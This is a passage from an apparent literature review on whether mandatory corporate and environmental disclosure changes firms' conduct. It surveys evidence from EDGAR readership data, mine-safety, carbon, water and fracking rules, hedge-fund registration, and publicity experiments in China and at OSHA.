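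The premise about lawmakers carries over well. Annual reports have grown many times longer since 1950, and each new form that officials receive takes staff attention away from the others. The premise about firms also carries over, perhaps with more force. A lender can gain from confusing a borrower, but a company that has broken the law has far more to lose from describing its conduct clearly. The Clery Act figures show that even institutions willing to report produce poor data when the definitions are hard to apply.

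The claims about recipients carry over least. Analysts read annual reports for a living, while a borrower reads a mortgage document once or twice in a lifetime. Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves explain how experts learn from long practice to recognise patterns that novices miss. Professional readers also don't share the patient's wish to let someone else decide, because their clients pay them to decide. They can still fail to understand a document, as James Chanos's team did with Enron's related-party deals.

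For filings, it is more useful to count readers than to work out what share of the public they are. A software company with a harsh licence loses only the customers who read it and walk away, so one reader in a thousand costs it almost nothing. But a company hiding a violation can lose heavily if a single reader publishes what they found. It also can't buy off careful readers as Comcast could, since all its shareholders own the same shares and suffer the same fall in price.

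### Who opens an annual report

The SEC must review each listed company every three years, so each has one guaranteed reader, though the SEC rarely reads a whole report. The best record of other readers is the log of the SEC's EDGAR database, which records each request for a document. Loughran and McDonald (2017), in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, used the logs for 2003 to 2012 and found that investors requested the average listed company's annual report only 28.4 times immediately after its filing. That figure covers the day of filing and the day after, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Who reads financial reports* (2018), which quotes the paper. The median company had just nine requests on the filing date, so a few popular companies raise the average.

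In the earlier invented example, each reader had a 1 percent chance of noticing the misconduct. The chance that at least one reader would notice it is about 25 percent with 28 independent readers and about 9 percent with nine. Public filings at many ordinary companies may therefore have fewer attentive readers than one might expect, and making them confidential would remove correspondingly less scrutiny.

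But the logs do not record people who read the same report on a company's own website, Yahoo Finance or a Bloomberg terminal, as Li and Sun point out in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns*. The count also covers only the first two days, while a journalist or a claimant's lawyer may open the document years later. Drake, Roulstone and Thornock (2015), in *The Determinants and Consequences of Information Acquisition via EDGAR*, examined all traffic on the site from 2008 to 2011. They found that the average user visited only a few times a quarter, but a small group visited almost daily and opened many filings. If these regulars do most of the careful reading, a firm's exposure depends on whether they happen to look at its filings.

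Professionals also dominate the readership of Form 8-K, which companies must file soon after an important event such as a merger or a change of auditor. In *Who Pays Attention to SEC Form 8-K?*, Ben-Rephael, Da and colleagues (2018) found that institutional investors paid more attention than usual to a company on the day it filed, and even more on the day of the event. They found no clear pattern among private investors. Many professionals evidently knew the news before the company filed the form, which makes it harder to attribute their later actions to the filing.

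Automated downloads make up a large part of the traffic. Researchers who want to count human readers remove them, although some come from robots that investors use. The University of Notre Dame, which distributes a cleaned version of the logs, says its staff reduce more than 15 billion raw records to about 220 million by filtering out robots and irrelevant entries and combining the remaining requests into daily totals for each filing.

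*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), by Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang, found that companies with more machine readers wrote filings that were easier for software to process and avoided words that the software would count as negative. Counting only human downloads therefore misses readers that companies care about. However, these are changes in wording and don't show that disclosure disciplined the companies.

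### Warnings that investors missed

Share prices offer another way to check whether anyone pays attention to filings. *Got Information?* examined annual and quarterly reports filed between 1996 and 2001 and measured how far each company's share price moved, up or down, beyond what the wider market would explain. These movements were reliably larger than usual on the day of filing and the next day or two. The response was stronger for annual reports than for quarterly ones and grew over the period. A small number of downloads therefore does not mean that the market ignores filings, because a few well-funded investors can move a price.

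Investors can also miss important changes in company reports. Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, in *Lazy Prices* (2020), compared the text of American companies' quarterly and annual reports from 1995 to 2014 with that of their earlier reports. Most companies reuse much of their text from year to year, so a substantial rewrite may mean something has happened. Companies that changed their wording a lot later had lower profits and more bankruptcies. Their share prices barely reacted when the reports came out, but fell over the following months. An investor who bet against the companies that changed most and bought those that changed least would have earned up to 1.88 percent a month more than standard measures of risk would predict. Changes in passages about lawsuits or senior executives were especially informative.

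Under Craswell's condition for dynamic disclosure, outsiders can discipline a company without valuing it correctly, but they must notice when it gets better or worse. Here they often noticed late. A manager who expects a delay of several months has time to sell shares or find another job. The companies had put the warning signs in their reports, though, perhaps because their lawyers feared the consequences of leaving them out. If so, the prospect of liability affected what the companies reported, but we can't infer from that how they ran their businesses.

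Investment advisers' filings contained information that helped predict fraud. Advisers registered with the SEC must file Form ADV, which covers, among other things, past legal and regulatory violations, conflicts of interest and who monitors the firm. In *Predicting Fraud by Investment Managers* (2012), Stephen Dimmock and William Gerken tested whether these disclosures could have predicted which advisers would defraud their clients. Avoiding the 5 percent of firms with the highest predicted risk would have allowed an investor to avoid 29 percent of the frauds and more than 40 percent of the money lost, whereas avoiding a random 5 percent of firms would have avoided only about 5 percent of the frauds. Because fraud is rare, most of the high-risk firms were honest, so the predictions would have been more useful for choosing which firms to inspect than for accusing any of them.

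The filings were valuable, but few people used them this way. Dimmock and Gerken partly blamed the SEC for not making advisers' old filings readily available, since an investor needed them to build such a model. Disclosure did not deter these advisers, who answered the questions and committed fraud anyway. Other advisers may have stayed honest, or dropped a conflict of interest, because they had to file the form. The study could not detect this effect because it had no comparable group of advisers who were free not to file.

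### Who exposed the large frauds

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales identified who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, including Enron. Employees accounted for 17 percent of the detections, the media for 13 percent, and regulators outside the financial markets, such as industry regulators, for another 13 percent. Auditors accounted for 10 percent, the SEC for 7 percent and shareholders for 3 percent. These last three groups should have exposed most of the frauds if filings were the main way that outsiders discovered misconduct.

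Employees can see the invoices, the emails and the empty warehouse, so they can detect fraud without reading the annual report. They mainly lack a reason to report it, because whistleblowers often lose their jobs. Financial rewards seem to help. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of what it recovers, and this matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in industries where such rewards were not available.

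The SEC's figure is low partly because the agency reviewed far fewer annual reports in that period than it does now. The shares also show who spoke first, not what they had read. A reporter may start from a footnote, and an employee may realise that the company is lying only after comparing its published accounts with what happens at work. In the employee's case, the filing turns a private problem into a public false statement. Even so, the figures give little support to the idea that professional readers of filings catch most large frauds.

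They also cover only frauds that somebody caught. Dyck, Morse and Zingales returned to this problem in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), using the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors and came under much closer scrutiny than other companies. If they had been no more dishonest than other companies, the extra frauds found among them indicate how many usually stay hidden. On this basis, the economists estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, and that about 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any given year, with a plausible range of 7 to 14 percent.

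All of those companies had to publish annual reports, so the duty to file does not prevent all fraud. The share might still have been much higher without that duty, and estimating the difference requires a comparison with companies that did not have to file.

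## Natural experiments: what firms did when disclosure became compulsory

In April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. The mine had received more than 600 citations for safety violations in the preceding 18 months, as Condon notes in *Rules Would Require More Environmental Risk Disclosure in Mining*. A senator from the state then added a provision to the Dodd-Frank financial reform bill that requires mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their reports to investors. Other mine owners have no such duty, so their mines provide a comparison group, which studies of fraud among listed companies lack.

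### Mine safety records that were already public

The rule added almost no new information. Mine operators already had to report safety information to the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that inspects mines, and MSHA published the records on its website. Dodd-Frank requires owners to repeat much of this in their annual and quarterly reports. For each mine, they must disclose items including serious violations, notices of a pattern of violations and fines MSHA has proposed (Mondaq 2012). They must also file a Form 8-K each time a mine receives an imminent-danger order, which indicates a particularly grave breach.

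Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines owned by SEC-registered firms with other mines. Woody reports in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that they examined 151 registered owners and found that citations per inspection hour fell by about 11 percent relative to the other mines. Dividing by inspection hours matters because inspectors usually find more when they spend longer at a mine. Injuries fell by 13 percent, and labour productivity by 0.9 percent.

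Operators report injuries themselves, so a company whose injury count now reaches its shareholders has a motive to record fewer. The small loss of productivity is useful evidence that conduct really changed, because stopping work to secure a roof slows a mine down, while leaving an injury off a form does not. Citations, which inspectors write, also fell.

The operators already had the records, so measuring something for the first time can't explain the improvement. The new rule mainly placed the records where more people would notice them. In the exposure formula, it raised n, the number of readers, and left the information almost unchanged. Christensen and colleagues could therefore attribute the improvement to awareness rather than to new information.

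Christensen and colleagues looked for evidence in the stock market that the disclosures had reached new readers. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that the median share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points more negative when a citation appeared in an 8-K as well as on MSHA's website than when it appeared only on the website. Mutual funds' ownership of a company also fell more than twice as much after an imminent-danger order if the company disclosed it in an 8-K. Funds dedicated to socially responsible investing reacted especially strongly. Christensen and colleagues called SEC forms "the billboards of the financial community" and inferred that investors had either not known about the MSHA data or had found them hard to use.

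The evidence about investors is weaker than the evidence about safety. An early version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, put the average loss of firm value after an imminent-danger disclosure at only 0.39 percent. *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* (Olsen et al., 2020) found no market reaction to coal companies' periodic safety disclosures, and in most cases none to accidents that killed one miner. The two studies could both be right, since investors are more likely to notice an 8-K about one imminent-danger order than a table in a quarterly report. If so, investors overlooked most of what the rule requires firms to disclose, and the pressure came from a few alarming filings.

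Another possible explanation is that disclosure made executives, as well as investors, more aware of safety. Chief executives and finance chiefs must certify annual and quarterly reports, and shareholders can sue over false statements in them. An executive who used to leave safety to the mine managers would now see the citations every quarter before signing. Awareness may have grown in both groups, and a comparison of mines can't separate the two effects.

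### Carbon emissions of British companies

In 2013, Britain began requiring listed companies incorporated there to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Individual power stations, steel mills and other large sites already reported their emissions to a public European register, because they needed permits under the EU's emissions trading system. Until then, a reader who wanted a company's total had to work out which sites it owned and add up their emissions.

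Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, did this adding up for the ten years around the change. They compared sites across Europe owned by British listed companies with sites owned by listed companies from other EU countries. Emissions at the British-owned sites fell by about 8 percent relative to the others, and the companies' gross margins did not change significantly. They thought the size of the effect might surprise people because the site-level figures were already public and more than two-thirds of the British companies were already disclosing emissions voluntarily.

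The register is a strong source because it has the same verified figures for both groups before and after the rule, but the estimate has changed considerably. In their 2020 draft, Downar and colleagues estimated a reduction of 14 to 18 percent and found that production costs rose by an average of 9 percent. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated a reduction of about 16 percent for the same law, but they used voluntary reports and outside estimates of emissions instead of the register.

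Even 8 percent may overstate the benefit to the climate. Both groups bought permits in one capped market, so a permit that a British company no longer needed could go to a company in the comparison group. If that happened, total emissions would fall by less than the study suggests, and the gap between the groups would exceed the British companies' own cuts. The law introduced other environmental reporting duties at the same time, and Downar and colleagues could not rule out that these contributed to the cuts.

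Companies had been measuring emissions at their sites for years but, despite the maxim that what gets measured gets managed, they apparently still had reductions left to make when the totals went into the annual report.

### Tap water

Since the late 1990s, every community water supplier in America has had to prepare an annual water quality report for its customers. The report lists the contaminants the supplier found and any violations of federal standards. Only suppliers with at least 10,000 customers must mail it, and the largest must also post it online.

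Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 Massachusetts water suppliers from 1990 to 2003 in *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008). Large suppliers had been violating the standards about once every two years. Those that had to mail their reports cut their total violations by 30 to 44 percent compared with smaller suppliers that did not have to. *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, Bennear and Olmstead's own summary, reports that the more serious health violations fell by 40 to 57 percent.

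Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) later extended the work to 46,900 suppliers across the country in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, using a different size threshold. Suppliers with more than 500 customers had to publish the report, for instance in a local newspaper, while smaller ones only had to provide it on request. The researchers matched suppliers above the threshold with similar ones below it. After 1998, average annual health violations fell by 0.023 above the threshold and rose slightly below it, a difference of 0.039. Suppliers above the threshold had previously averaged 0.127 violations a year, so the difference was about 31 percent of their earlier level. The full model, which also allows for supplier size, gave about 33 percent, and the improvement lasted for at least the four years the researchers could observe. The effects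 of mailing and online posting were less certain, although mailing was the requirement that seemed to matter in Massachusetts.

The researchers changed their minds about the cause. Bennear and Olmstead first favoured political pressure from customers, and thought suppliers were unlikely to have learned anything, since they already monitored their water and reported violations to the state. In the national data, however, the effect did not vary with customers' income, race, education or politics, as it might have if angry voters were the cause. Baker and colleagues therefore thought the most likely explanation was perhaps learning and better processes within suppliers, though they had no data on processes to test this.

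If staff learned how to reduce violations by compiling the report, this is the best evidence in the group for effects inside the firm. But the study's design counts against that explanation. Suppliers just below the threshold had to compile the same report, so this learning should have reduced violations on both sides of the threshold. The difference between the two groups was publication. Managers may have worked harder because they expected their neighbours to see the report, and that expectation need not vary with income or politics.

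The violation records are another weakness. A government audit estimated that states correctly reported only 76 percent of health violations to the federal database. Earlier research in Massachusetts had also found suppliers timing or choosing their water samples to avoid detecting a violation. Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally because that required collecting paper files for every supplier. They did check whether suppliers were adding more disinfectant to kill bacteria, which can create chemicals that may cause cancer, and found no sign of this.

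### Rivers near fracking wells

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, extracts oil and gas from shale by pumping in fluid at high pressure, and it produces large amounts of salty, toxic wastewater. Around 2010, many American states began requiring operators to disclose their name, the location of each new well and the chemicals in the fluid.

*Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025) measures the effect of these filings through water quality, so its results do not depend on the filings being accurate. It uses 325,351 surface water measurements, taken from 2,209 watersheds between 2006 and 2019, of four substances common in fracking wastewater: bromide, chloride, barium and strontium. Because states adopted their rules at different times, the study could compare watersheds with fracking to nearby ones without it, before and after each rule. Concentrations fell by 9 to 14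 percent, although the decline in bromide was generally not statistically significant.

Several further tests support the conclusion that the rules caused the decline. Concentrations did not fall significantly where companies drilled only conventional wells, which the rules did not cover. Concentrations near a fracking site usually spike between 91 and 180 days after drilling starts, when the well produces most of its wastewater, and this spike shrank by 22 percent. Spills and leaks became less likely. Operators drilled slightly fewer wells, but those they drilled produced as much as before, so most of the improvement seems to have come from more careful handling of waste.

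Bonetti and colleagues also collected unusually direct evidence on how the rules worked. Soon after the rules took effect, local newspapers wrote more about fracking's environmental impact, more people volunteered with groups opposed to it, and protests increased. Water quality improved more in counties that had a local newspaper or environmental group, and in places where listed companies owned more of the wells. It improved again when a central website made the filings easier to find.

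Local people could see from the filings who was drilling and where, and that was apparently enough to put pressure on operators. The filings did not report how much salt reached the water, and the volunteers and reporters could rarely have proved which operator polluted a particular river, because several often worked in the same watershed. Growing opposition to fracking could have produced both the disclosure rules and the cleaner water. The researchers tested whether public pressure, politics or economic activity explained when each state acted, and concluded that the timing was plausibly unrelated to them.

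### Hedge funds

Hedge funds are private investment funds for institutions and wealthy people. Some exaggerate their returns, and researchers can detect this statistically, for example when a fund reports suspiciously few small monthly losses and many small gains. In 2004 the SEC adopted a rule requiring many hedge fund managers to register. A court struck the rule down in 2006, and Dodd-Frank brought registration back in 2010.

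In *Hedge Fund Regulation and Fund Governance*, Honigsberg (2019) used all three changes and found that regulation reduced misreporting. Much of the regime is "comply or explain", which lets a fund ignore a recommended safeguard if it discloses that it has done so. The disclosures cover how a fund is run rather than how well it has performed. After the rules applied, funds made changes such as hiring or replacing an auditor, which she linked to more accurate reporting of returns. Having to admit to a weak safeguard apparently led some managers to fix it. According to Stanford Law School, in a 2016 version of the work she attributed the improvement to mandatory disclosure rather than more intensive enforcement.

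Dimmock and Gerken, who also showed that Form ADV could help predict fraud, studied the 2004 registration rule and its removal. Misreporting fell among newly registered funds compared with those already registered, and rose again among funds that chose to deregister. Both effects were stronger for funds near an SEC regional office and for funds whose examiners were more experienced. But registration involved much more than disclosure. Dimmock and Gerken explain that managers who registered also had to appoint a chief compliance officer, keep emails and other internal communications, retain valuation records and place clients' assets with a qualified custodian.

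Distance from an SEC office should matter if managers behave better because they fear an inspection, but make little difference if they do so only because investors see the disclosures. The hedge-fund studies are therefore good evidence that the duties as a whole improved behaviour, but weaker evidence about the effect of disclosure alone. Because Form ADV is public, the studies also don't isolate the effect of reporting to officials.

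### The Toxics Release Inventory

The Toxics Release Inventory is the most famous American example of disclosure changing conduct, and among the hardest to assess. In 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Congress ordered many factories to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals every year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in the inventory. Reported releases fell by nearly half within about a decade, and supporters of disclosure have cited the drop ever since.

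Early research on share prices seemed to explain the fall. James Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in June 1989 when the EPA first published the data. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their reported releases by more than others in their industries. The data were evidently news to investors, and managers seem to have responded to the fall in share prices.

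Konar and Cohen had to measure the cuts with the companies' own reports, so how the companies responded is less clear. The law let factories estimate their releases without installing monitors, so changing the calculation method could lower the reported number. A factory also dropped out of the inventory if its use of a chemical fell below a threshold, even if it still released some. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that these exits could account for up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

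In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with concentrations measured by the EPA's air monitors. Large reported reductions did not always correspond to similar reductions in the air. They also tested the reports against Benford's law, under which about 30 percent of the numbers in many natural data sets begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with 9. People who make up numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern. Reports for lead and nitric acid, two closely regulated chemicals, did not fit it.

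The tests show that one can't treat the reported decline as a measurement of the actual decline, but neither proves that factories lied. A monitor picks up pollution from every source nearby, and an engineer who rounds a rough estimate can disturb the pattern of first digits without intending to deceive.

There is also no record of what factories released before they had to report, so studies of the inventory have to begin after disclosure did, as Bonetti and colleagues point out. Releases would probably have fallen somewhat even without the inventory, because air-pollution law became stricter in 1990, the EPA ran a voluntary programme to reduce some of the same chemicals, and several states began requiring factories to write pollution-prevention plans. The inventory very likely caused some real reductions, but nobody knows how much of the reported fall they represent.

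### Surgeons and restaurants

Some disclosure rules change conduct in ways lawmakers did not want, as Ben-Shahar and Schneider noted of hospital ratings. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can often see risks that the records omit.

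In *Is More Information Better?*, David Dranove and colleagues (2003) tested whether surgeons were avoiding the riskiest patients. They used the records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994, with other states as the comparison group. Death rates among people who had the operation can fall simply because surgeons choose healthier patients, so the researchers also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, a group that surgeons do not select.

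The study found that patients selected for bypass surgery in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere. More people had the operation, but the increase was among patients who were less ill. Publication disciplined doctors and improved the matching of patients to hospitals, but overall, treatment cost more and health outcomes were worse, particularly for the sickest patients.

The figures cover only the first few years of the report cards, and Dranove and colleagues acknowledged that the long-term effect could be better. Even so, their result is a reason for caution about any study that judges a disclosure rule by the number firms must disclose, because that number can improve while the outcome people care about gets worse.

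Restaurant hygiene grades were for many years the favourite example of successful disclosure. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest inspection. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent relative to the rest of California. The drop in admissions was especially persuasive because restaurants don't control hospital records, whereas scores could have risen because inspectors became more lenient once a bad grade could ruin a business.

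Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the hospital admissions in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more hospital data and separate records of illnesses that doctors must report. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades began. This made illness in Los Angeles unusually high beforehand, so it would have fallen more than in the rest of the state even if restaurants had not had to post grades.

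They then ran the same test on other counties in Southern California, none of which had changed its grading, and found the same apparent effect. The 20 percent figure was the best evidence that grades protected customers, but it does not show that they prevented illness. Grades may still have made some kitchens cleaner.

### How reliable the estimates are

The restaurant case took sixteen years to unravel, and few published natural experiments get that much scrutiny. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used AI agents to re-examine 324 finance and accounting papers based on 13 natural experiments, including the Dodd-Frank Act. The agents rebuilt the data, tried to reproduce each paper's main estimate, and then recalculated it under many combinations of reasonable choices about samples, definitions and statistical methods.

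They reproduced 42 percent of the main estimates that claimed an effect in a particular direction. For an average paper, 68 percent of the alternative calculations pointed in the published direction, but only 25 percent were also statistically significant at the 10 percent level. Papers that compared changes in two groups, as most of the studies described here do, were less robust than papers that compared cases just on either side of a cut-off.

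Some of these failures come from the re-analysis rather than the papers. The agents had the original researchers' data or code for only 20 of the 324, and adding noisy data can make a true effect lose significance. Gao and Xiao do not think a credible result must survive every reasonable choice. Still, their work suggests trusting the direction of a published effect more than its exact size. The UK carbon estimate, for example, shrank between draft and print.

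The fracking result deserves the most confidence because the outcome was measured in water samples, not taken from operators' reports, and many separate tests agreed. The mining result is also strong, although part of it relies on injuries that operators reported. The Toxics Release Inventory deserves much less confidence as a measure of real reductions, despite its fame.

*Assessing Post-Reform Changes in Risk Disclosure Quality* (2026) examined Japanese listed companies before and after a reform of risk disclosure. Companies wrote more about their risks and linked them more closely to their strategies, but the text became harder to read and the descriptions remained abstract and formulaic. The study did not test whether companies took fewer or better-judged risks, so it does not show whether the reform changed their conduct.

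### The readers behind the results

Almost all the filings in these studies had outside readers, or at least managers had good reason to expect some. Investors could see the mining and carbon figures, neighbours could see the water reports, and campaigners used the fracking disclosures. So the results don't show that filings discipline firms when nobody reads them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider could accept most of these results without giving up their argument about customers and patients. Craswell's dynamic disclosure describes the successes better, though in several of them the pressure came from investors and neighbours rather than buyers.

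Three of the cases also suggest that filings with few readers can leave firms with substantial room to improve. Mine operators, British-owned factories and American water suppliers were all measuring their performance and reporting it to an authority before the rules changed. MSHA could already fine the mines, and water suppliers already broke the law if they exceeded a limit. Yet safety, emissions and water quality improved further once the same information reached a wider audience.

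The earlier requirement to record injuries for MSHA may still have made mines safer. These studies can't measure that effect, because both groups of mines were already reporting when the comparison began.

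## Studies in which the audience changed and the duty to report did not

The mine-safety rule showed existing records to new readers, but it also gave mine owners another disclosure to prepare and executives more to certify. A more direct test of outside readers' effect would change only who sees the firm's reports and keep its reporting duties the same. Staff would then measure, record and sign off on the same things as before, so the work of compiling the report couldn't explain a change in conduct.

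Such a test still doesn't show how an audience affects a firm. The firm might lose workers, customers or investors, or readers might embarrass an official into enforcing the law. The studies closest to this design reach different conclusions about which of these matters most.

### Complaints about Chinese factories

China requires its largest industrial polluters to install automatic meters, which send hourly readings to local environmental officials. Until 2013, only the government and the monitored firms could see the readings. Provincial websites now publish them in real time, with each plant's legal limits. Even so, more than 33 percent of the firms broke a limit in 2019. Officials had the evidence, but they had wide discretion over penalties and an interest in keeping local factories busy.

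*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when members of the public complain about such violations. The experiment ran from May to December 2020 and covered all 24,620 plants in the system, which produce more than three-quarters of China's industrial emissions. Every day, twelve graduate students checked the readings and discarded false alarms, such as spikes after a plant had stopped production. Volunteers from environmental groups then complained about the real violations. The researchers had randomly assigned each plant to a group that determined what kind of complaint it would face. The results below come from the 2022 draft.

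| Group | Share of plants | Response to a violation | Violations compared with no complaint | Sulphur dioxide concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 1/7 | None from the volunteers | – | – |
| Private complaint | 5/7 | A direct message, web form or hotline call to officials, a call to the firm, or calls to both | About 24% lower | Slightly lower, not statistically significant |
| Public complaint | 1/7 | A post on Weibo, a platform similar to Twitter, that tagged the local environmental agency | About 62% lower | 12.2% lower |

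Public complaints also reduced the concentration of chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, by 3.7 percent. Almost all the improvement came from plants that had broken a limit in the weeks before the experiment.

These plants could improve quickly because most already owned the necessary equipment. When the researchers accompanied inspectors on visits, they learned that firms sometimes switched off their treatment systems to save energy. In the readings, plants that faced public complaints often went from breaking the limit to emitting less than 40 percent of it, as one would expect if they had turned these systems back on.

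A firm could also improve its readings by tampering with the meter, but Buntaine and colleagues found no increase in missing hours or suspiciously low readings. They also compared sulphur dioxide levels at air-quality stations that the firms could not influence. Levels were about 3.5 percent lower in cities where they had exposed 95 percent of the plants to possible complaints than in cities where they had exposed 70 percent, although this estimate is imprecise.

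The same comparison tested whether officials had simply moved their attention from some plants to others. If they had, plants that faced no complaints would probably have polluted more in cities with more complaints, but there was no clear sign that they did.

### Why public complaints did more

Public and private complaints gave officials the same facts in nearly the same words, so ignorance of the violations can't explain the difference. Buntaine and colleagues suspected that officials feared public attention. Regulators had told the researchers that avoiding public unrest was a central aim of the job, and that several directors of local environmental bureaus had lost their jobs after protests about pollution.

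The researchers hired a marketing company to add about ten "likes" and "shares" to a random half of the Weibo posts, which otherwise received fewer than one on average. Officials became about 40 percent more likely to reply to these posts, from a base of 15.5 percent, and their replies more than doubled in length. The chance of a documented on-site investigation or audit rose by more than 60 percent.

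Other explanations had less support. Privately calling both the firm and the officials was no more effective than calling one of them, so making both aware of the violation was not enough. The posts did not prompt other citizens to complain. Makers of finished goods, who might worry more about their public image, did not consistently respond more than other firms. Officials did not do more when a volunteer threatened to tell higher authorities. A threat to contact newspapers also had no significant effect, though some of those estimates were imprecise.

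This is strong evidence that publicity makes regulators act. It doesn't show how much of the 62 percent fall in violations came from regulators' response to publicity, because the experiment with likes measured what officials did, not what the plants emitted. Some managers may have cleaned up because they disliked seeing their firm named.

The exposure formula treated outside readers and official investigations as independent, but in this experiment officials were more likely to use evidence they already held when other people could see whether they did. Making a filing confidential might therefore remove both outsiders' ability to hurt the firm and one of the regulator's reasons to open the file. The experiment did not test this directly, because even the volunteers who complained in private had found the violations in public data. Officials in other countries may also have less to fear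 from an angry post.

The other reason for caution is that the volunteers worked from scripts and relied on students to find the violations, each of whom spent four or five hours a day on the readings. During the same months, other citizens sent the government 271,859 complaints about pollution, but only 5,478 of them, about 2 percent, concerned violations by the monitored plants. Most people complained about a smell or dirty water near their homes. The experiment therefore measures what diligent readers can achieve, which is much more than publishing the data had achieved by itself.

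Buntaine and colleagues modeled the complaints in their study partly on ones that people already made. One environmental group had posted 1,579 such complaints on Weibo in 2018, using the same data as the study. The researchers left open how to get more citizens to take part without being asked.

### Press releases about workplace safety

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace-safety law, inspects very few of the workplaces it regulates. In 2016 OSHA and its state counterparts were responsible for about 8 million workplaces and conducted 75,000 inspections. In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications but did not announce the policy, so managers typically learned of it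 by reading about another employer's penalties.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared workplaces near a facility whose penalty was just above the cut-off for a press release with workplaces near one whose penalty was just below it. The two penalties were almost the same, but the first was much more likely to appear in the news. Johnson adjusted for offices not following the cut-off strictly. In a 2017 draft, he found that crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by 26 percentage points and reduced violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres by 0.45 per inspection. If the press releases caused the whole reduction, each one prevented about 1.7 violations per inspection (0.45 ÷ 0.26), a 73 percent fall from the average of 2.36 at similar workplaces near a facility just below the cut-off.

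The effect shrank with distance, from about 36 percent within ten kilometres to 30 percent within fifty, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Workplaces in other sectors did not respond. The publicised facility's neighbours also had fewer inspections triggered by serious accidents, which suggests that they changed their conduct and not just the state of the workplace on inspection day.

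Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. He explained the arithmetic to the trade magazine Safety+Health in its article *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. In the three years after a typical press release, OSHA inspected about 311 workplaces in the same industry within fifty kilometres, and violations there were about 30 percent lower. An earlier study had found that an inspection reduces violations at the same workplace by 48 percent. With these rounded figures, 311 × 30 ÷ 48 gives about 194, close to his figure of 210.

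The estimated number of inspections needed to match one press release depends heavily on the area counted. The draft included only workplaces within five kilometres and put the number at 40 or more. Both versions include a press release's effect on neighbouring workplaces but an inspection's effect only on the workplace inspected. If inspections also deter violations at neighbouring workplaces, the comparison is too favourable to publicity. OSHA also has to inspect a workplace before it can issue such a press release.

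It is unclear whether neighbouring facilities improved because they feared embarrassment or because they feared OSHA. The agency did not plan more inspections near publicised facilities, so, unlike in China, extra inspections don't explain the improvement. But managers may have expected more inspections. David Michaels, who headed OSHA from late 2009 to 2017, told Safety+Health that the main effect of the press releases was to make the agency more visible.

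Johnson tried to separate fear of publicity from fear of inspection. If managers had read the articles to learn what OSHA was looking for, they should have mainly corrected the violations described there, but other violations fell at least as much. The publicised facilities also seemed to improve, although they already had first-hand experience of OSHA's enforcement. Johnson considered this second result only suggestive because the sample was small. Neither test rules out a general fear of inspection.

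His best evidence for another explanation is that violations fell by almost four per inspection where unions were strong but did not fall where they were weak. He concluded that employers wanted to avoid costly demands from workers who had read the news. But areas with strong unions differ from other areas in many ways. Workers can also ask OSHA to inspect, so the regulator may still have been part of the threat.

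Customers can react too. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised the manufacturer's violations. Edwin Foulke, who had led OSHA before Michaels, agreed that companies hate the press releases but doubted the releases could reduce injuries across an area, because too many other things affect safety. The comparison around the cut-off addresses much of this objection, since those other influences should be about the same on both sides.

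The press releases described what inspectors had found, not what firms had reported, so they are evidence about how an audience affects firms and only indirect evidence about how filings do.

### Towns that lost their newspaper

In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) found that after a local daily closed, violations at nearby facilities of listed companies rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent, although the facilities' legal duties did not change. The much larger rise in penalties suggests that the violations became more serious.

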